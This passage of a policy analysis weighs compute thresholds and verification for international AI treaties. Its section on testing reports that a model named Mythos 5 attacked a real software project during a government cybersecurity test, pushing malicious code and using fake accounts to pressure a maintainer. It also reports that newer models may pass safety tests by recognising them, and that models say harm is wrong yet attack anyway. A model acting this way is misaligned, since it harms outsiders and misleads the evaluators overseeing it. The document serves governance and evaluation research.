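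Some of this time passes before a treaty binds anyone. For a model that took 10^24 FLOP when a treaty opened for signature, the table shows how much compute the same model would need when the treaty entered into force.

| Treaty | From signature to entry into force | FLOP needed by then, g = 3 | FLOP needed by then, g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 4 months | 7 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 |
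| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20 months | 2 × 10^23 | 10^21 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 27 months so far | 8 × 10^22 | 10^20 |
| START | 40 months | 3 × 10^22 | 10^18 |

The real delay is longer because negotiators settle on a figure before signing. A treaty that took as long to take effect as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would lose most of a tenfold margin at the slower rate. At the faster rate, a treaty would have to take effect about as quickly as the two-party missile treaty to be in time.

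However, the last figure in the table is hard to believe. An H100 running at full speed performs 10^18 FLOP in about 17 minutes. Efficiency may have improved 60-fold in one recent year, but it can hardly keep improving that fast for long.

### Where 3 and 60 come from

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives the range of 3 to 60, but the two ends measure different things over different periods.

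The lower figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about threefold a year. Their estimate covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Several later estimates are similar. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a factor of about 3.5, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates ranging from roughly 3 to 4.

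The upper figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, the analyst drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Averaging the slopes of these lines, with weights chosen by judgement, gives 60× per year, while the median slope gives 16×. The analyst forecast about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2× and 200×.

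Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took another route. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The annual gain in efficiency is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the oldest two Llama families gave 5 and 4, and the newest gave 20, because the estimate is very sensitive to k. The full range ran from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50.

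Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature, much of which uses Epoch AI's own data. It gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and acknowledges that the guess is subjective and might change from day to day.

| Estimate | g | Years for 10^24 to fall to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 2.6 |
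| Epoch AI | 10 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 | 1.1 |

MIRI's analysis measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how little compute a follower needs to repeat what a leader has already done. That is the right measure for a treaty that must keep a known danger out of reach. But followers often train on text generated by larger models, so a treaty that stopped leaders from building larger models might slow followers too. Rates measured during a race could therefore overstate progress under a ban.

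### Does progress have a constant rate?

The formula assumes that g is the same every year and at every scale. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if g were 10 a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but the two designs do not look that different.

Better data may explain part of the gap. Another explanation is that some improvements help more as training runs get larger. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining to such improvements. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trends to 10^23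 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, but this is a bold extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 10^18.

If the study is right, the formula is too pessimistic about very small training runs. Methods that save a lot of compute at 10^26 FLOP may save much less at 10^22, so the requirement would fall more slowly as it approached the reporting floor. However, AI could push the rate up by doing more of the research.

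Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold progress back for more than a few months. Without such restrictions, a treaty could lower its compute limit on a schedule, but the limit would have to fall quickly. Halving it every two years would keep up with efficiency gains only if efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If efficiency tripled each year, the limit would have to fall ninefold every two years.

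### What OpenAI's loss data add

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text after pretraining (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. To calculate it, one gives the model a text it has not seen, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the results. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka 2026) explains the calculation step by step. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that gave it 60% would score 0.51.

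OpenAI reported scores for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, found that log-perplexity in these data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

This does not mean that g is seven times larger, because loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they find better methods, and OpenAI's chart gives dates without training FLOP. Raschka would have liked to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the bend: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI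 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, which fits that account. Broader measures of capability do not show the same bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers offered in December the hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use long outputs.

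The data are therefore weak evidence for any particular value of g, but better evidence that one company's progress can stall for years and then jump. A treaty limit that changes on a fixed schedule would be poorly suited to that pattern.

Pachocki also proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that under this proposal companies would agree on common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A perplexity limit would go out of date more slowly than a compute limit in one respect, because a more efficient method lowers perplexity and so automatically brings a model closer to the limit.

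A limit based on pretraining loss would miss gains from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica also relays Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. In a treaty, rival states would also need a common test that none of their developers had trained on, because loss depends on the test text and on how each developer divides text into tokens.

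### When ordinary models pass the line

Legal limits based on computing speed were going out of date before AI treaties existed. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under American export limits meant for supercomputers. Apple boasted about this in an advertisement, and the US government soon raised the limits.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also out of date. GPT-4, the leading model when it was released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the threshold. Two years later, xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times the threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that may be. The only models on its list above 10^26 are Grok-3 and, by a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4. The list runs only to about mid-2025, so the present totals are certainly higher.

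Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated from trends such as investment, chip prices and the number of notable models released each year. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

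All these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as highly precise, because many developers no longer publish how much compute they used. When it infers compute from benchmark results, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. The total would be much higher under a law that counted every variant.

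Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. The European Commission can raise the EU's threshold. But raising a threshold lets more models with dangerous abilities fall below it. In Epoch AI's main projection, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. If regulators raised a threshold at that pace while the compute needed for some dangerous ability fell threefold a year, the ratio between the two would grow almost fourteenfold every year.

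Under a ban, unlike a licensing rule, officials don't face a growing number of applications, because nobody may lawfully exceed the banned level. But the ban also stops developers from training harmless models above that level. The number of such models will probably grow, and with it the pressure to relax the limit.

### Compute spent after training

A developer can also improve a trained model's results by using more compute at inference, so that the model can reason at greater length or try a problem several times. Thresholds based on training compute do not count this additional compute.

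It is hard to say how much of recent progress came from inference alone, because developers increased inference and reinforcement learning at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on some measures, though one of the four measures showed no acceleration. A treaty limit on training compute can count reinforcement learning, which is a form of training, but it would miss inference.

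*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey published in September, compares only three threshold regimes: the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order of 2023 and Britain's non-statutory approach. It finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference compute. California's law, which the survey does not cover, also counts only the compute used for training and later modifications towards its threshold.

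Adding inference compute to the training total would not fix this. Generating one token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If ten million people each received 10,000 tokens a day, their harmless conversations would add up to 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks. A single dangerous project that used a billion tokens would take only 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, far below every proposed threshold. A limit on inference would have to be based on how much compute one task uses, or on what the task is.

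Barnett prefers to stop dangerous models at the training stage, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards. Barnett adds that a model that became dangerous only with a great deal of inference might still need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

### A first filter

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds were shortsighted. According to Ansari, Hooker's case rests on the fact that more training compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that the relation between the two changes as developers find better methods and new ways of using finished models. Setting a fixed figure assumes that this relation is settled. Even at the slowest common estimate, four years of efficiency gains would make a given amount of compute about 80 times as effective, which supports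 Hooker's main point.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly reply that critics expect too much of them. They see a threshold as a first filter that picks out models for a closer look. How those models are treated then depends on tests of what they can do. Ansari's survey gives the latest version of this position, which is that thresholds remain useful as a "pre-screen" but can't govern what happens after training. Erben and colleagues, who wrote one of the most detailed defences, also limited their proposal to training and left the enforcement of rules on inference as an open problem.

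The argument that a threshold is only a first filter works well for the EU, where crossing 10^25 FLOP leads to tests and paperwork and the Commission can also designate a smaller model. If the threshold catches too many models, companies lose some time. The argument works less well for a treaty that bans training above a number, because the threshold then decides which models may be built before any of them can be tested. The argument therefore supports the MIRI draft's reporting level of 10^22 FLOP better than its ban at 10^24. Even a reporting level needs regular revision so that it doesn't miss dangerous models.

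### Which labels have lasted?

Model categories go out of date too, particularly when a label that implies a rank is defined by a fixed number. Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. By May 2025 it knew of at least 324 such models, so the label no longer indicates much about size. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the same figure as one sign that a model is general-purpose. That use has aged better because the figure sets a minimum and was never meant to identify the leading models.

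"Frontier" can be defined by a moving threshold or a fixed one. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released, so the threshold rises as the largest models grow. California's law fixes the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which will soon cover dozens of models that are nowhere near the frontier if the projections are right. A moving definition keeps the word accurate but would suit a treaty badly. There are always five largest models, whether or not any of them is dangerous, and a threshold that rises with the largest models does not limit their growth.

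The 2023 US executive order regulated "dual-use foundation models", which had to have at least tens of billions of parameters. Parameter count has turned out to be a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and took as much compute to train, yet it does much better on a standard test of knowledge. A threshold set at GPT-3's size would not have covered it. "Reasoning model" might have been no better as a legal category. Epoch AI uses the term in its research but acknowledges that the line between reasoning models and others is not clean.

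"General-purpose AI model" has held up well since the EU adopted it, because it describes what a model can be used for and today's leading models still fit. The weaker word may be "model". Ansari points out that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent once a developer gives it tools, a lasting memory and a program that keeps it working towards a goal. Much of the agent's ability then lies outside the model. The whole agent still fits the Council of Europe's definition of an AI system, but a rule about models covers only one part of it.

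## Can compliance be verified?

Supporters of compute limits argue that inspectors can check a number but not a purpose or a risk. We can test that argument against the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. Both ban weapons by purpose, in technology-neutral words, but the first has a large inspection system and the second has none.

### One kind of ban, with and without inspectors

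The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but the same bacteria are illegal if the government wants them for a weapon. Anyone checking compliance would therefore have to work out what the government intends.

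The Biological Weapons Convention does not assign anyone to verify compliance. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or an ally may have a veto. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many send nothing, and no inspectors check what the others send. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

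The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted a violation. The United States and Russia still accuse each other of breaches.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a very similar ban. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. But this treaty also has an annex with three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and sets declaration and inspection rules for each. States must also declare plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, and most routine inspections of industry take place at these plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)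 carries out the inspections.

| Chemical | Peaceful use | Routine checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin (Schedule 1) | Research on protection, in small amounts | A state may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, and inspectors visit the declared facilities that make them |
| Thiodiglycol (Schedule 2) | Inks and dyes | Plants declare more than one tonne a year and can expect inspections above ten |
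| Phosgene (Schedule 3) | Plastics | Plants declare more than 30 tonnes a year and may face inspections above 200 |
| Chlorine (unlisted) | Water treatment | None, because it is not an organic chemical, although using it as a weapon is still illegal |

On a routine visit to an ink factory, inspectors can compare the thiodiglycol the owners declared with the stocks, records and equipment on site, without having to prove what anyone intends. A party may also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

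The decision to list Novichok nerve agents shows what a list adds to a general ban. The agents were not in the schedules when someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The purpose-based ban already made the attack illegal, but states had no routine duty to declare a laboratory that made a few kilograms of these unlisted agents. In November 2019 the parties agreed by consensus to add them to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules. Since June 2020 states have had to declare facilities that make more than very small amounts, and the agents have counted towards the one-tonne limit.

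Two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a related agent. The OPCW found that the agent was similar in structure to the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. The general ban still covered it.

So a purpose-based ban can have an inspection system, provided the treaty also names things to inspect. The weapons themselves also explain part of the difference between the two treaties. Bacteria multiply, so a small sample can become a large stock, and the equipment for growing them is common in laboratories. Chemical weapons programmes have usually needed large plants. AI resembles both cases, because anyone can copy a finished model almost for free, but training a leading one takes buildings full of expensive chips.

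### What can an inspector see?

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips, read their serial numbers, measure the electricity they use and compare all this with the operator's records. But the inspector has to infer what a model can do, why its developer trained it and how likely it is to cause harm.

Suppose an inspector finds that a site draws 14 megawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site could be running 10,000 of them. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The inspector knows roughly how much the site could have computed, but not whether it trained a language model, answered customers' questions or simulated the climate. The estimate also depends on knowing which chips are inside, because newer chips do more work per watt.

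The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its Scientific Advisory Board, describes compute as something inspectors can measure in technically viable ways, for example through operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. How ready the tools are is another matter. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April and rated each on a four-point scale:

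- **Currently deployable:** working prototypes or products exist.
- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- **Requires research and development:** it is plausible but has no working prototype.
- **Speculative:** it is an idea without a clear route to building it.

The table gives the ratings for the monitoring mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it can show | Rating |
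|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Types of chip, hours used, network connections | Currently deployable |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are training AI | Currently deployable with cooperative operators, otherwise near-term |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is renting the chips, and for what stated purpose | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Currently deployable for coarse detection, near-term for identifying AI |
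| Counters built into chips | How many FLOP each chip has performed | Requires research and development |

These ratings are less reassuring for a treaty than for a domestic law. The classification software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who don't want to be identified. Even 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software were equally accurate on both kinds of job, it would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs. Ansari found no published study of the false-positive rate for power monitoring.

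Built-in counters would be the most direct way to answer the inspector's question. H100s already contain counters that track FLOP, but their designers meant them for debugging, not for checking on the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. If a government started in April 2026, enough of them would therefore be in use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. The proposed standard is modest. Equipment would have to show when somebody has tampered with it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, but would not have to make tampering impossible.

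Others are more hopeful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. They would install special-purpose checking hardware and build a data centre, verified by both sides, where they could run checks without revealing private data. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could start by auditing whether the jobs that use the most compute are capabilities research.

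Part of this disagreement is about what the treaty would require. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools still missing are those that would let the data centres restart. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) compares two ways of doing that. Inspectors could check that chips run only approved, finished models, or that training stays below a FLOP limit. Lui considers the FLOP limit arguably technically harder to check, though it would let some training continue. A compute limit is easier to verify than a duty to avoid catastrophe, but it may be harder to verify than a complete ban on training.

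### A FLOP figure needs counting rules

Two people honestly counting a developer's compute could disagree about whether it had obeyed a rule such as "No training run above 10^24 FLOP". Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such ambiguities create loopholes in laws that rely on thresholds.

A limit in FLOP is ambiguous if it doesn't specify the number format. A thousand H100s would reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days with 16-bit numbers, but would perform about twice as many FLOP in the same time with less precise 8-bit numbers. American export rules for chips deal with this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, which gives an H100 almost the same score in both formats. A treaty could do the same, but its limit would then no longer be in plain FLOP.

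Inspectors can also get different figures for the same training run when the developer repeats calculations. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. The usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out this extra work. If the developer recomputes all the intermediate results, the chips perform about 8 × parameters × tokens operations, so a run estimated at 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.3 × 10^24. An inspector who reads a counter on the chip will get the higher figure, and one who works from a description of the model will get the lower.

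The treaty must also define what counts as one training run. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but a fault ruins the last third and the developer repeats it. The chips have performed 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, although only 9 × 10^23 went into the finished model. Counting all of it would punish the developer for bad luck, but counting only what went into the model would require inspectors to decide which work the developer really threw away.

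The word "training" is also ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at each task. Producing them is technically inference, but it serves only to train the model and can take a large share of the compute. It is similarly unclear whether to count compute used by one model to write training text for another, or by a developer to test a model for dangers. Casper and colleagues want accounting rules that do not discourage responsible risk management, but counting safety tests towards the limit would discourage it.

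Nuclear arms negotiators have long settled such questions with counting rules that everyone knows are inexact. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. Inspectors could count bombers without finding out how many warheads each would carry in a war. Drafters of a compute limit could adopt similarly inexact rules, as long as they wrote them into the annex before the first dispute.

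### An audit that has to define "capabilities"

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies use less of their compute to make models more capable and more for safety research and serving customers. Every two weeks or so, each company would publish how it had divided its compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The auditor would have to classify the work as well as measure it.

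The company would log every job on its chips, including the user, the type of chip, the time and the model. For research jobs, it would also keep the code and datasets. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories using both AI and human judgement, and estimate how many chips stood idle. In one example, capabilities research uses 64% of the compute, serving customers 19%, other research 4%, and classifiers that look for misuse 4%, while 7% sits idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training. The published report would include an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities work.

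Verification depends on distinguishing capabilities research from other work. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if the same work also improves safety. A project to find out why a model makes mistakes in its code would probably count, because the answer could help build a model that programs better. They admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" and that there are many borderline cases. In their view, the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use the permitted compute to improve capabilities much. But an auditor can't check that condition without judging which projects improve capabilities, which requires the same unclear distinction.

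Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough on its own. They think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead the auditor. That figure is their estimate, not the result of a trial audit, and it assumes that the additional measures work. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail", having published quickly because they consider the situation urgent.

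Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. The blog version discusses a cap of 15% on capabilities work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by a year if it started in January 2027. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, which is a serious overrun but still far below the 64% in the example. The same error is a much bigger problem for a ban on large training runs. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 hours.

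Compute audits may also be necessary for rules that never mention compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the example of a rule that companies must wait before using a new model internally. An auditor can confirm that a company is waiting only by knowing what all its chips are being used for, since the forbidden work could be done on any chips left out of the audit. A technology-neutral treaty duty may likewise need specific measurements to support it, much as the purpose-based ban on chemical weapons relies on declared tonnes of thiodiglycol.

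### Testing a model that suspects a test

Outcome-based and risk-based duties require evidence about what a system does. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a regime that would let companies move faster or slower according to the risk they pose, and calls it ideal if governments ran it well. But risk assessment is subjective, so this regime would be more vulnerable to malicious or incompetent officials than one based on compute.

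Tests of models could make the assessment less subjective, but recent results show how hard they can be to interpret. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, for which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios. In each one, a model had a hacking exercise to complete and could go beyond it by attacking outsiders.

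Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. A treaty inspector would have trouble interpreting this drop, because the newer models also suspected far more often that they were in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models behaved better or were just better at recognising the test. Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

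A low rate can have other causes too. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles rather than the harm the attack would do, so it might have attacked more often in an easier setting.

Verifying compliance requires observing what a model does, as well as questioning it. The researchers recreated the July incident and added 16 pieces of information to the model's working notes, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 about this, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run they observed when they let it continue the task. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

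These experiments took place in simulations and covered only hacking exercises. They also measured what models tend to do, while a capability clause concerns what models can do. But capability tests would have a similar weakness if models recognised them and held back. A failed safety test is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong, but a passed one shows compliance with a treaty only if the inspector can rule out other explanations for the result.

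### Evidence that belongs to the company

Some outcomes concern a whole company rather than a single model. For example, states worried about runaway progress might want to forbid AI from speeding up AI research beyond a certain rate. The evaluator METR has tried to measure this speedup at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team worked on the measurement for 11 weeks between August and October. The team examined internal performance data, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

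METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. However, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If a treaty forbade companies from more than doubling their rate of improvement, Anthropic could be judged well within the limit or well over it on the same data.

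Most of the evidence is also secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR had seen this evidence and kept the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

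Even a threshold that a company writes for itself can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

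An international inspectorate could have stronger powers than METR, which worked with Anthropic's permission. Nuclear and chemical inspectors already see confidential information and report conclusions without publishing all of it. But Anthropic's reason for the redactions would apply even more strongly between states, because companies in the country asking to see the evidence could profit from it.

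### Accuracy or verifiability?

Finke describes this problem as a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. An accurate condition tracks the danger the treaty addresses, while a verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether a party has met it. The two usually conflict because progress in safety research or in society's ability to cope with AI is hard to establish beyond dispute. A fixed expiry date, for example, is verifiable, but AI may be just as dangerous the day after it as the day before.

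Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by preserving national sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking applies to the conditions for relaxing or ending a treaty, not to its limits. Finke assumes a compute limit like the one in the MIRI draft and asks when the parties should raise it. There are several reasons for putting accuracy first:

- **Fear.** Finke assumes that governments would see AI as they saw nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that frightened would accept inconvenient or imperfect checks, as they accepted international nuclear inspections.
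- **Benefits.** If advanced AI could make countries much richer, then keeping the limits after the danger had passed would be very costly.
- **Pressure.** Companies with money at stake would work hard to satisfy the condition, whatever its purpose. They could satisfy a poor proxy without making AI any safer.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The limits would remain numerical during this time. Finke believes that restrictions based directly on dangerous capabilities may one day be possible, but that nobody yet has a definition of them that would withstand determined evasion.

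The weakest part of the ranking is that it places verifiability low. Finke assumes that the great powers would face few material penalties for a breach and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But a breach harms a state's reputation only if others can detect it. Under that assumption, verifiability should arguably rank higher, even for the conditions that end a treaty. Otherwise, a party could declare the danger over and resume training while the others were still debating whether it was.

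Arms-control negotiators have generally put verifiability first, because a government that can't check on a rival has little reason to restrain itself. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt the government would accept, rather than a scientific calculation. After the talks failed, the parties accepted a less accurate ban that they could check, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

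The Biological Weapons Convention supports choosing limits that can be verified, since its wording matches the danger closely and the Soviet Union still violated it for years. But verifiable limits can fail too. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not their numbers of warheads, which satellites could not. Both then fitted many missiles with several warheads each, so the number of warheads kept rising without breaking the agreement. Under a compute limit, AI capabilities could likewise keep rising if training methods improve and the limit stays the same.

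According to Daley, more inspection can reassure one side but expose the other's secrets. If the parties restrict access to protect those secrets, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use it to demand more access. Better AI analysis makes this problem worse because inspectors can learn more from the same records, including things they were never meant to learn.

Daley considers a less ambitious agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training models. Inspectors would compare the declarations with chip inventories and usage records, and would not have to decide whether a model was dangerous. Even this agreement would appeal only to governments that valued a warning about their rival's progress more than the chance to surprise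 that rival.
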